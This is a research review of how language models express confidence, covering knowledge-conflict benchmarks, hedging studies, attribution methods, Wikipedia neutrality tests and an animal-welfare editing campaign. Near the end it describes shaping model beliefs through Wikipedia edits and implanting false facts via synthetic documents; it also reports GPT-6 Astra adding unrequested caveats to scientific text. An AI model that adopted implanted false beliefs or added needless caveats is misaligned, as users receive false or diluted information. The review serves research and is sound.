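Marjanović and colleagues then gave the models a short Wikipedia passage with each question. For disputable questions, the passage contained one of the disputed words. For static and temporal questions, it contained either the original answer or a similar but false one. The researchers counted a model as *persuaded* if it switched to the passage's answer and *stubborn* if it kept its own, different answer.

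| Kind of fact | Persuaded: Llama-2 | Persuaded: Mistral | Persuaded: Qwen2 | Stubborn: Llama-2 | Stubborn: Mistral | Stubborn: Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 78.4% | 70.5% | 61.5% | 6.2% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| Temporal | 61.0% | 51.6% | 44.8% | 9.4% | 7.0% | 7.5% |
| Disputable | 63.8% | 62.5% | 59.5% | 9.4% | 6.5% | 7.4% |

All three models were easier to persuade about static facts, although for Qwen2 the gap between static and disputable facts was only two percentage points. The researchers found this surprising and worrying. Developers often give chatbots passages from the web to keep their answers up to date, but passages were least effective at correcting the models on facts that change or are disputed.

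Some resistance to a single passage is reasonable when a claim is disputed. Someone who knows nothing about an obscure village should believe an encyclopedia about which district it is in, but one passage that says "Smyrna" shouldn't convince someone who knows that scholars disagree about Homer's birthplace. The results don't show whether the models resisted for this reason.

Semantic entropy, the variation in meaning among a model's own answers, didn't help to predict which answers a passage would change. For Llama-2's answers about temporal facts, its correlation with the persuasion score, which measures how far a passage shifts the model's probabilities, was 0.003. The number of edits to the fact on Wikidata was a better predictor, with a correlation of −0.27, meaning that passages tended to shift the model less on facts with more edits.

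A passage that contradicts itself can barely reduce a model's stated confidence. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, asked GPT-4o 200 science questions, and its stated confidence averaged 92.5%. With a passage that supported the right answer, the average rose to 98.6%. When they added sentences that contradicted half of the passage, it was still 97.7%. GPT-4o was right to rely on the true half, and its accuracy rose from 73% with no passage to 90.5% with the contradictory one. But these questions had right answers, and if GPT-4o treats a balanced passage about the *Iliad* in the same way, it could choose a side and sound just as sure as if the passage had presented only one.

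### Do reverts identify real disputes?

A revert shows only that two editors wanted different text, not that informed people disagree. DYNAMICQA needs only one revert to treat a claim as disputed, while the controversy measure M counts only pairs of editors who have reverted each other. The list of controversial articles and the human checks partly make up for this weak evidence, but DYNAMICQA acknowledges that some misinformation may have got through.

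Some of the pairs may not be disputes, because the checkers had instructions to keep pairs in which one answer includes the other, such as "Danish" and "Scandinavian". Editors may argue about which word to use for a Danish composer, but both are correct, so a model that sometimes gives one and sometimes the other is right every time.

Like M, the method can miss arguments about how firmly to state a claim, because it looks for swapped words and deleting "probably" isn't a swap. Changing "disputed" to "established" would count, but the checkers discarded adjective pairs they couldn't turn into a meaningful question. DYNAMICQA therefore tests whether models are unsure about what editors disputed, but it can't show whether firmer wording makes models surer.

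Marjanović and colleagues expected the effects to be weaker in larger models but lacked the computing power to check. Little work has followed. In January 2026, *Where Knowledge Collides* counted only two notable studies of conflicts within a model's memory, including DYNAMICQA. *Memory vs. Context?*, published in September 2026, examines conflicts between a model's memory and a passage, but it leaves out disputes by assuming that every fact has one stable answer, and it uses only open models of limited size. Nobody appears to have repeated the DYNAMICQA comparison on the far larger models that most people now use.

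### Questions with several right answers

The "Danish" and "Scandinavian" problem affects many measures of internal confidence. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with headache pills. Suppose a model is asked 20 times for the active ingredient in Tylenol and says "acetaminophen" 18 times. A method based on how often the answers agree gives that answer a confidence of 90%. Suppose the model is then asked 20 times to name any over-the-counter headache drug, and it says "acetaminophen" six times, "ibuprofen" 12 times and something wrong twice. It is still right 18 times, but the method now gives "acetaminophen" a confidence of only 30%.

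To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers, such as "Name one person who received this award between these years". They varied the number mainly by changing details such as the range of years. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters.

| | One correct answer | Two | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 55.4% | 59.9% | 61.7% |
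| Confidence from semantic entropy | 60.8% | 57.9% | 49.7% | 45.2% |
| Confidence from agreement between answers | 51.3% | 48.9% | 40.2% | 35.9% |
| Confidence the model states | 94.8% | 94.7% | 93.1% | 92.3% |

Questions with more correct answers were easier, but the model's confidence, measured by how often its answers agreed, was lower on them. On questions with six correct answers, the model was right 61.7% of the time. Its confidence was 35.9% by agreement and 92.3% by its own statements, so it looked seriously underconfident on the first measure and seriously overconfident on the second. The drop in agreement from one correct answer to six was nearly three times as large as for the version with 8 billion parameters, probably because the larger model knew more of the correct answers.

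This makes high entropy on a disputed question hard to interpret. If a model attributes the *Iliad* to one poet in half its answers and to several in the other half, it may be unsure, or it may have learned that both positions have serious supporters. A model's answers may vary more when it knows more about the dispute, so larger models could score higher on a repeat of DYNAMICQA, even though Marjanović and colleagues expected weaker effects.

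Wang, Ni and colleagues fix the problem for their own questions by adding up the probabilities of several likely answers, which works because all the answers can be correct at once. This would be a mistake for the authorship of the *Iliad*, because "one poet" and "several poets" can't both be true. The sum would make the model look certain even if its probability were split between the two.

A better format for an unresolved dispute is a list of the possible answers with a probability for each, such as 60% for one poet and 40% for several. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) reports that models trained to answer this way were better calibrated on medical diagnosis, where several conditions can fit the same symptoms. Asking a model without this training for several answers worked much less well.

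### Do models hedge more when a claim is disputed?

Most users never see probabilities, so they judge a model's confidence from its wording. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, includes a test of hedging on contested subjects. The paper's system uses one model to look for patterns in another's behaviour and checks each pattern statistically. In this test, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash looked for subjects on which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered without hedging. The paper's examples of suitable questions include "Do seed oils cause systemic inflammation?" and "What was the primary cause of the Bronze Age collapse?"

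A program counted hedging words in each answer. The researchers assumed that a well-calibrated model would hedge on at least 67% of contested questions, so they looked for subjects on which GPT-4o-mini hedged in less than 67% of its answers. Among their methods that guaranteed a limit on false findings, the best found an average of about 12 such subjects per run of 600 questions, and nearly all of these findings held up on 100 new questions.

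GPT-4o-mini couldn't identify these subjects itself. When the researchers asked it to describe its own behaviour, it suggested an average of 7.5 patterns per run, of which fewer than one passed the check. Asking a chatbot where it tends to be overconfident is therefore unreliable.

The 33% threshold is a guess about how often a good model would answer without hedging. With 100 questions, about 42 unhedged answers exceed it at the usual 5% significance level, so a model could hedge on most questions about a subject and still count as overconfident. The search was designed to find unhedged answers, so the number of patterns it found doesn't show how common they are overall.

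The biggest gap is the lack of a comparison between contested and settled claims. The paper's appendix describes the test as covering both, but gives instructions only for contested topics. The published results therefore don't show whether GPT-4o-mini has learned which claims are disputed. It would have learned a good deal if it left out hedges in 45% of its answers about the Bronze Age collapse and 90% of its answers about the boiling point of water, but nothing if both figures were 45%.

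Counting hedging words can also mislead. "Martin West argued that one poet composed the *Iliad*, but other classicists disagree" presents the question as open without using "may", "probably" or "perhaps". *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of political answers, avoids this problem by having a language model grade each answer from 1 (no hedging) to 5 (no clear position). Under its grading instructions, opposing arguments count as hedging, along with caveats and statements of uncertainty. The sentence about West would therefore count as hedged because it mentions the disagreement. But the scale can't distinguish a model with low confidence in its answer from a confident one that describes the opposing view fairly. For contested claims, it would be better to report hedges and attribution separately, because Wikipedia's rules also treat them differently.

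Even when a model hedges, its wording may not reflect its internal confidence. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) used a collection of 12,800 political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact to compare how certain an OpenAI model was about whether a statement was true with how firmly it worded its explanation. The two were only weakly related, and the explanations were much too firm when the model was unsure. People's impressions of how firm the explanations sounded also had little connection with the model's internal certainty, so careful readers couldn't have corrected for the mismatch.

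Models also tend to state high confidence whatever the task. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes earlier research in which stated confidence averaged 94% across tasks, regardless of how good the model's explanations were.

### Too little confidence in well-supported claims

Firm wording can also correct a model that would otherwise be too cautious. For settled science, the danger is false balance. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that Llama, Qwen and Mistral models did not retreat towards it even when the users asking about established scientific findings were sceptical of the consensus. Llama's score for language asserting the consensus nearly tripled, from 0.066 to 0.185, while Qwen's rose by less and Mistral's barely changed.

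None of these models became underconfident, but Llama's reaction isn't ideal either. A user's scepticism is not new evidence about the climate or vaccines, so it shouldn't change how sure a well-calibrated model is. Explaining the consensus at greater length to somebody who doubts it may still be helpful. In an unresolved dispute like the one over the *Iliad*, the same reaction would be harmful, because the model would sound surer in response to reasonable doubts. The experiment covered only settled science, so it doesn't show whether models do this.

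Some of the newest models are too cautious in a different setting. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers, all written before ChatGPT existed, so that each paragraph would hold up under peer review. They counted a claim as softened if the model weakened it or limited it to the conditions tested in the original paper, and as retracted if the model said that the claim, as originally made, was false or unproven.

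| Model | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8% | 0.2% |

GPT-6 Astra also added qualifications that had no basis in the paragraph it was revising, such as a warning that the results did not establish some conclusion. In paragraphs analysing results, it added about 1.3 of these qualifications per 100 words, while the originals contained 0.04. Claude and DeepSeek models added almost none.

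Two doctoral students compared GPT-6 Astra's revisions with the full papers to find out whether this caution was justified. Most of the retractions were justified, because the authors had overstated their claims or explanations. Most of the added qualifications told a careful reader nothing new. In a small test, readers found the revisions harder to read and thought the authors sounded less certain.

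How much the models hedged depended heavily on the request. When Liao and colleagues asked them only to polish a paragraph, even GPT-6 Astra added almost no qualifications. It added many more when asked for text that would survive peer review, and about 80% as many as that when asked to make the paragraph scientifically accurate, with no mention of reviewers. When asked to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warranted, it added fewer, but still far more than when polishing.

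A test that uses only one form of request could therefore make the same model look overconfident or underconfident, depending on which form it uses. If these habits carry over to encyclopedic questions, GPT-6 Astra could return the flat statement that a single poet composed the *Iliad* when a user asks it to tidy up an essay, but give several caveats when asked to check the essay. Neither response would show how sure the model is that the statement is true.

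## Do models learn when to sound certain, or only how?

A model could learn from an encyclopedia which claims deserve firm wording, or it could learn only the firm tone, with its plain declarative sentences and no "I", "probably" or named source. A model that learned which claims deserve firm wording would sound sure that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* but unsure who composed the *Iliad*, while one that learned only the tone would sound equally sure about both.

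Famous examples are a poor test of whether a model has learned when to sound certain or only how. A model that has read many cautious passages about the *Iliad* might repeat their caution from memory but fail to recognise unresolved disputes elsewhere. Claims whose usual wording the model has never seen make a better test. Learning the editors' judgment wouldn't always help either, because a model that learned it from the Croatian edition in the 2010s would have sounded certain about the wrong claims.

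### How GPT-3 reacted to words of certainty

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, ran an early experiment on this, mostly with GPT-3. They followed each trivia question with the beginning of an answer, such as "I think it's", and let the model finish the sentence. They classified 31 of the 50 beginnings they tried as weakening the claim ("Maybe it's") and 18 as strengthening it ("I'm certain it's"); the other was a plain "It's". They took 200 questions from each of three collections and 53 about capital cities from a fourth.

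GPT-3's accuracy averaged 47% after phrases expressing uncertainty and 40% after phrases expressing certainty. People show the opposite pattern, since those who say they are certain are usually right more often than those who say "maybe". On one collection of questions, GPT-3 got 42% right after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Verbs that presuppose that the answer is true accounted for most of the drop. After "We realize it's", GPT-3 named only 14% of the capitals correctly, although it got a perfect score after many other phrases.

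The gap between doubtful and confident phrases shrank in later models, from about eight percentage points for GPT-3 to five for a version with post-training and three for GPT-4.

Several of the phrases cited Wikipedia. The table shows GPT-3's accuracy with some of them.

| Beginning of the answer | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | Jeopardy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 27.5% | 45.0% |
| "Wikipedia says it's" | 57.5% | 33.5% | 34.5% |
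| "Wikipedia confirms it's" | 60.0% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| "The internet says it's" | 58.5% | 30.0% | 37.0% |
| "Online says it's" | 66.0% | 31.0% | 36.0% |

Mentioning Wikipedia helped on Natural Questions, whose answers come from Wikipedia, and hurt on the other two. Across all six models and four collections, "Wikipedia says it's" led to 40.8% correct answers, significantly more than no phrase, but "The internet says it's" led to 41.6%. GPT-3 therefore doesn't seem to have responded to Wikipedia as a special authority. The strength of the verb also made little difference. Accuracy with "confirms" and "says" never differed by more than 3.5 points, about one standard error for 200 questions, and neither verb was consistently better.

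To explain why certainty hurt, Zhou and colleagues searched The Pile, the open training corpus. In its section from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, phrases of certainty appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 in answers, while phrases of doubt appeared 222 times in questions and 436 in answers. People who answer questions on these forums tend to hedge, often out of politeness, so a model that imitates them would associate hedges with correct answers.

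Half of this explanation depends on the phrase "I know", which accounts for 245 of the 280 expressions of certainty in questions. People asking for help often write things like "I know this is basic, but". Without "I know", the rates of certainty are almost identical, at 34 per million words in questions and 35 in answers. The pattern for doubt depends less on one phrase, since answers contain more than twice as many hedges as questions even without "I think", the most common hedge.

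Numerical expressions of confidence caused similar trouble. GPT-3 got 57% of the TriviaQA questions right when the opening was "I'm 90% sure it's", and its accuracy was usually lower after openings with "100%" than after those with "90%". In a sample of 100 uses of "100%" in the forum posts, 44 were negated, as in "not 100% sure", and only three expressed complete certainty.

This suggests that GPT-3 had learned how people use words of certainty in conversation, which isn't always how a dictionary defines them. We can infer much less from it about encyclopedias. A Wikipedia article sounds sure because it contains no phrases expressing certainty, and only the plain "It's" among the 50 beginnings resembles that.

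### When models choose their own hedges

Zhou and colleagues also tried to teach GPT-3 to express its own confidence, using 50 worked examples. In one version, the examples added a phrase such as "I'm sure" whenever the model had given the correct answer a probability above one half. GPT-3 learned to use such phrases but learned almost nothing about when to use them. On 100 new questions, it was right about 79% of the time whether or not it added one. When the examples taught it to express doubt instead, it learned a little about when to do so, and was right 74% of the time when it hedged and 83% when it didn't.

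Newer models do better, but mainly at deciding whether to hedge at all. Earlier studies had judged models' hedges by what people take the words to mean. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) sets an easier standard, which is whether a model always uses a given hedge at the same level of confidence. A model that uses "perhaps" in an odd way could still meet this standard, because a listener could learn what the model means by it.

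The researchers tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions and told them to hedge when uncertain. To measure a model's internal confidence in a sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and calculated the share that didn't contradict the sentence. They then averaged this share over all the sentences in which the model had used a particular hedge.

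The confidence that each model attached to a hedge varied between sets of questions. GPT-5's average confidence when it used a hedge on one set predicted its confidence with that hedge on similar questions to within 11 percentage points, but the error was 26 points on a different set. Different hedges also stood for similar levels of confidence, so "probably" and "possibly" meant nearly the same thing.

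Most models ranked their expressions in a fairly consistent order from one task to another, but Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the expressions. When they left it out, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for the largest Qwen model. (It barely changed for a smaller Qwen model.) So these models had often learned something about when to speak plainly, but little about how much doubt to express when they hedged.

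Stated percentages can work better than hedges. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 96% of the time for one model and 94% for the other. This is evidence that stated confidence is not just tone. But the estimates are rough because the models made only nine and eight mistakes, and rewording the request for confidence without changing its meaning moved the stated confidence by four to eight points on average. On claims from biographies, confidence differed only modestly between supported and contradicted claims.

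### Tracing stated confidence to training text

These experiments show how models behave, but not which training texts produced that behavior. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tried to identify those texts in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*. Their method, TracVC, is a form of *training-data attribution*, which estimates which training texts most influenced a given output.

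In this method, the model answers a question such as "Who was the person who escaped from Alcatraz?" and then, when asked, gives the probability that its answer is correct. A search engine then finds two sets of ten texts in the training data. Texts in the *content* set share words with the question and answer, so they might include an article about Alcatraz. Texts in the *confidence* set share words with the request for a probability and the number the model gave, so they might include a text about confidence scores that is unrelated to prisons. The search engine uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight.

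TracVC then estimates how much each text influenced the stated confidence. For any piece of text, one can calculate a *gradient*, the direction in which training would adjust the model's numbers to make that text more likely. If a training text and the model's response have gradients pointing the same way, learning the first would also have made the second more likely. The influence score is the cosine similarity between the two gradients:

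ψ(d) = g(d) · g(r) / (|g(d)| |g(r)|)

g(d) is the gradient for training text d, and g(r) is the gradient for the whole response, including the question, the answer and the stated confidence. A score of 1 means the two gradients point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated.

Finally, the method compares every content text with every confidence text, which makes 100 comparisons per question, and divides the content texts' wins by their losses:

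ccr = (comparisons where the content text scores higher) / (comparisons where the confidence text scores higher)

If the content texts were the better match for the model's response in 44 of the 100 comparisons and the confidence texts in 56, the ratio would be 0.79. A ratio below 1 means that texts about confidence in general matched the response better more often than texts about the subject of the question did. It doesn't mean that the model was overconfident or that its answer was wrong.

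Xia and colleagues applied this to versions of Ai2's OLMo models, using 4,817 questions from five collections. They also examined the post-training of a Llama model.

| Model | Pretraining texts | Post-training texts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 |

The confidence texts won about 56% of the comparisons for OLMo2-13B, while the content texts won about 59% for the smaller OLMo2-7B. Xia and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to superficial patterns, such as the way people express certainty. They conclude that a model may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

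One model with 13 billion parameters and two with 7 billion are too few to support that conclusion firmly. The two OLMo 2 models were also pretrained on largely the same text, so a difference in exposure to encyclopedic prose such as Wikipedia's can't explain why one ratio is below 1 and the other above it.

Some results suggest that the ratio measures something real. OLMo2-13B had a higher ratio on questions it answered correctly, as expected if it had learned the relevant facts from the content texts, but the smaller models didn't show this pattern. Different stages of post-training raised the ratio in some models and lowered it in others, but it usually stayed on the same side of 1, so the researchers suspected that pretraining matters more.

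Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the attribution is noisy. BM25 can miss a relevant text that uses different words, and ten texts are a tiny sample of a corpus with billions of documents. The result can also depend on how influence is summarized. In more than half the questions, the most influential text for OLMo2-13B was a pretraining text about confidence, yet the content texts had the higher average influence. The researchers searched for pretraining texts in a public index of Dolma 1.7, an Ai2 corpus. Ai2 built a newer mix for OLMo 2, so some of the retrieved texts may not have been in its training data.

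When the researchers removed the stated confidence from the response and recalculated, the ratios barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.75 for OLMo2-13B and from 1.42 to 1.41 for OLMo2-7B. They take this as a sign that the method is robust. It could also mean that the ratio depends mostly on the question and the request for a probability, and little on the confidence the model stated.

The biggest problem for studying encyclopedia framing is how TracVC sorts texts. A Wikipedia article that states flatly who escaped from Alcatraz contains no words like "probability" or "confidence", so TracVC would put it in the content set. If the article's firm tone had made the model more confident, TracVC would count that as influence from content. The ratio therefore can't show whether a model copied an encyclopedia's tone. The questions also had accepted factual answers, so the results don't show where confidence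 about disputed claims comes from.

### Can models apply Wikipedia's own rule?

Models that had learned the editors' judgment should be able to recognise sentences that break the neutrality rule. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested this with sentences that Wikipedia editors had changed between 2004 and 2019 to make them neutral. Half the test sentences were originals and half were the editors' corrections, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

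GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and a Mistral model averaged 58% accuracy at labeling sentences as biased or neutral. Giving them the text of Wikipedia's policy, or ten examples of editors' decisions, made no significant difference. The best ordinary prompt reached 63% with GPT-4, and a prompt that GPT-4 had improved with its own worked explanations reached 64%. ChatGPT 3.5 labeled too many sentences biased, while the Mistral model labeled too many neutral.

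The models relied heavily on giveaway words such as "brilliant", even when the sentence attributed the word to somebody. One sentence reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite, and GPT-4 labeled this an opinion presented as fact. The Mistral model made the same mistake with a sentence reporting that Iran's rulers had denounced neckties as decadent. Both models missed the distinction at the core of the neutrality rule, between an attributed claim and one in Wikipedia's own voice.

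Still, the 64% result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. Each label reflects one editor's decision about one sentence, and another editor might have disagreed. In an earlier study, people asked to identify the biased word in such sentences did so only 37% of the time. The models were also given no sources, so they couldn't check whether a firm claim had enough support.

Ashkinaze and colleagues then had GPT-4 rewrite 200 of the biased sentences in several ways. It removed 79% of the words that editors had removed, but editors had removed only 37% of the words that it removed. Excluding common words such as "the", editors removed an average of 2.4 words per sentence and added 1.4. GPT-4 removed 5.8 and added 8.0, although half of its instructions told it to change as little as possible.

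Two of the researchers read 48 of GPT-4's rewrites and found that the most common unnecessary additions were hedges and remarks that gave both sides. To a sentence about a software feature, GPT-4 added a warning that support for it "can vary". Another sentence said that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" many conditions. The Wikipedia editor changed this to the firmer "treats". GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" in one version, and in another it avoided saying whether the clinic treats these conditions by writing that it "provides services" for them.

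When GPT-4 tried to write like a neutral encyclopedia, it often hedged more than Wikipedia's own editors. This doesn't fit well with the idea that models simply absorb Wikipedia's firm tone. The extra hedging doesn't show good judgment either, since the software feature needed no warning. When 147 people compared rewrites without knowing who had written them, they chose GPT-4's as more neutral about 70% of the time. A preference for this style could therefore also have come from the human ratings used in post-training.

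Interviews with Wikipedia editors also suggest that language models don't write in Wikipedia's style by default. In *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025), editors describe heavily reworking text from language models to match the site's tone, and one had noticed English expressions that Wikipedia articles don't normally use.

Newer models have improved only a little on the detection test, at least up to late 2025. *Evaluating LLM-Based Bias Detection on Wikipedia* (Ahamed, Wang and Matthews, 2026) tested three Claude models on 400 sentences from the same collection of edits. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 69% when the prompt explained the neutrality rule. Without the explanation it scored 51.75%, because it called 378 of the 400 sentences neutral. Anthropic has since released much stronger models, which may do better.

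The 17-point jump suggests that Claude could use the rule once it was stated, but didn't apply it unprompted. Even then, it caught loaded language more readily than unwarranted certainty. In a separate test on 201 sentences that editors had considered biased, a simple prompt produced the label for loaded language 187 times and the label for unwarranted certainty once. When the prompt included definitions or examples, the certainty label appeared between 13 and 32 times. Nobody had established how many of the sentences actually expressed unwarranted certainty, so these figures don't give an error rate.

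The prompts may have added to the confusion. One told the model to change "claims to cure cancer" to "is used to treat cancer". This follows Wikipedia's guidance against words that cast doubt on a speaker, but it also removes doubt that readers might need. Ahamed and colleagues found the most disagreement with editors on medical sentences, at 64%, though the sample included only 14.

Models can learn this judgment. Johnson and colleagues report that smaller language models specially trained on editors' neutrality decisions have generally performed well at assessing tone in Wikipedia articles. Their training data includes the text before and after each edit, while ordinary pretraining on finished articles includes only the text after.

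### An experiment that would isolate encyclopedic prose

The evidence supports imitation in the limited sense that models pick up habits of expression from their training text, and their hedges match their internal confidence only roughly. But none of these studies shows that training on flat encyclopedic prose makes a model's answers flatter, and GPT-4's rewrites are evidence against it. To test this, researchers would have to change the style of the training text without changing its content.

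Researchers could answer the question about tone by using WRAP, the paraphrasing method that Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Rephrasing the Web*, and measuring the models' confidence as well. *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* (2024) tested the method again with several styles, including an encyclopedic style and one for toddlers. It scored the models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and language, none of which measures calibration.

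Suppose they invent 2,000 claims, such as who composed an imaginary poem, so that nothing else in the corpus discusses them. For half the claims, 95% of the passages in the training text give the same answer. For the other half, only 60% do. The researchers then write an additional article about 1,000 of the claims, 500 of each kind, and train separate models on different versions of these articles:

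| Version of the articles | Wording for the 95% claims | Wording for the 60% claims |
|---|---|---|
| Careful encyclopedia | Firm | Describes a dispute |
| Firm encyclopedia | Firm | Firm |
| Firm blog | Firm, in a chatty style | Firm, in a chatty style |
| No articles | None | None |

The test would use the 1,000 claims that have no article, so the models couldn't repeat memorized wording. If a model learned judgment from the careful encyclopedia, it would answer firmly on the 95% claims and hedge on the 60% claims, and it would separate them better than the model trained without articles. If it learned only tone, it would become firmer about both.

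Comparing the firmly worded encyclopedia text with the firmly worded blog text would show whether encyclopedic style itself affects how firm the answers are. If both made the answers equally firm, the cause would be unhedged writing in general, and Wikipedia would be only one source of it.

Researchers would also need to record the model's internal confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to each test claim. The passages about these claims are the same in every version, so the probabilities should stay near 95% and 60%. If the wording became firmer but the probabilities did not change, the model would have learned only to sound more certain.

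Researchers would have to check the paraphrased articles for lost hedges. They should ask questions in both a conversational and an encyclopedic style, because a model might use the firm tone only when a prompt resembles an article. They should also test each model before and after post-training. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that base models used far fewer expressions of confidence than models trained to follow instructions, so researchers who tested only the finished chatbot could attribute to Wikipedia a pattern that came from post-training.

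## Does changing Wikipedia's text change what a model says?

A group of volunteers called the Pro-Animal Wikipedians adds sourced material on animal welfare to Wikipedia articles on subjects such as restaurant chains, supermarkets and politicians. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) used 125 of the group's edits, in 115 articles, to test whether editing Wikipedia affects language models. They conclude that a small editing campaign "measurably shapes" how models handle a topic. Their experiments support only the narrower claim that training on text about animal welfare makes a model better at predicting text about animal welfare. The experiments didn't vary how editors worded a claim, so they don't test the effect of wording.

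### An editing campaign on animal welfare

Brazilek and colleagues took 36 passages that the group had written and paired each with another passage from the same article, on a subject such as the company's history or the location of its stores. They then wrote 80 questions about animal welfare, such as "What is Supermarket D's animal welfare policy?", and 90 about other matters, such as how many stores Supermarket D has. (The paper hides the companies' names.)

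The researchers matched questions with passages using TrackStar, an attribution method that, like TracVC, compares gradients. It ranks passages by how well their gradients match the question's. The model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. By chance, the group's passages would make up half of the top five for each question, on average. They made up 68.0% for questions about animal welfare and 51.7% for the others. The second figure is close enough to half to be chance.

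The control passages took only 48.3% of the top places on questions about topics like history and stores, which is a little odd because those are the topics they covered. TrackStar may therefore match passages to topics less reliably than the 68% suggests. It also ranked only these 72 passages, and it can rank a passage that a model has never trained on, so the result doesn't show that Llama 3.1 had learned anything from the group's edits.

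The other attribution method, MAGIC, estimates the effect of removing a passage from the training text. Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller, 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 118 of the group's edits and 118 random Wikipedia passages, saving a record of each training step. MAGIC then works backwards through those steps from the finished model's loss on a question to calculate how much each passage contributed to that loss. They repeated this five times with the passages shuffled, because the order can affect the result. In every run, all ten of the most influential passages for questions about animal welfare were the group's edits, compared with four to six of the ten for the other questions.

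Each edit had a small effect. On average, removing one of the group's edits would have raised the loss on the animal welfare questions by about 0.003 more than removing a random passage. The researchers checked MAGIC by leaving out five subsets of passages and comparing the real effects with the predicted ones. In every run, ranking the subsets by real effect gave the same order as ranking them by predicted effect. This is reassuring, though in a single run the two rankings of five subsets had a 1 in 120 chance of matching by luck. The paper's p-value of less than 10⁻²³ makes the check look much stronger than that.

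Finally, Brazilek and colleagues trained one copy of the small model only on the edits and another only on the random passages. They measured *perplexity*, the exponential of a model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 8.4 means the model was about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 8.4 equally likely ones.

| Model | Perplexity on the group's text | Perplexity on other Wikipedia text |
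|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Trained on the group's edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Trained on other Wikipedia text | 12.4 | 11.4 |

Training on the edits cut the model's perplexity on the group's text by 29%. Training on random Wikipedia passages cut its perplexity on those passages by 26%, so the edits' effect was not unusual. Both gains may come partly from memorization. The paper's abstract calls the test text "held-out", but according to its description of the method, each model was tested on the two sets of passages used for training.

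### What the controls leave open

Suppose one editor adds to an article, "The chain promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens by 2025," and another writes, "Campaigners say the chain has broken its promise to caged hens." Training on either sentence would make a model assign a higher probability to a question about the chain's hens, while training on a paragraph about store locations would not. Comparing the group's edits with passages on other subjects therefore can't separate the effects of wording and topic. To show that framing matters, the researchers would have to compare the two sentences with each other.

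Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future studies use animal welfare text by other writers as the control. They chose not to compare each article before and after the group edited it because the shared subject matter would have weakened the contrast, but a study of framing needs the subject matter to stay the same.

The edits that most often ranked highest contained many concrete details. One described a restaurant group's commitment to phase out eggs from battery cages and a charity's criticism of the group's slow progress. Brief statements of a politician's position rarely ranked near the top. If anything, this suggests that the models responded more to names, dates and events than to tone.

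The questions listed in the paper have no answers attached, so the researchers appear to have used MAGIC to measure how well the model predicted the words of the questions. They say they did not measure what a chatbot tells people. They still argue that the edits have "already shaped" how the leading models handle animal welfare, and that the effect would be only two to five times weaker in those models than in their experiments. To get that estimate, they compare the leading models' training text with the roughly one trillion tokens they assume for the small model's pretraining. But they measured the effect during fine-tuning, when the group's edits made up half the passages. If the edits average 200 tokens each, all 118 would make up less than two billionths of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. The researchers also assume that developers repeat Wikipedia several times, which Ai2 no longer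 does. A tiny share can still matter for an obscure claim that few other pages discuss, but these experiments don't test that.

The authors also have a stake in the answer. Gnauck belongs to the group whose edits they studied, Brazilek works for an organisation that tries to make AI more compassionate towards animals, and the paper recommends editing Wikipedia as an inexpensive tactic for advocates. The paper discloses its authors' affiliations with animal welfare organisations. These ties don't make the measurements wrong, but it would be worth having people with no stake in the campaign repeat the study.

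### How much text it takes to change an answer

Training on enough text can change what a chatbot tells people. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught false facts to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, which had already been through post-training. For each fact, they had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated the fact as true, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then fine-tuned Llama on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

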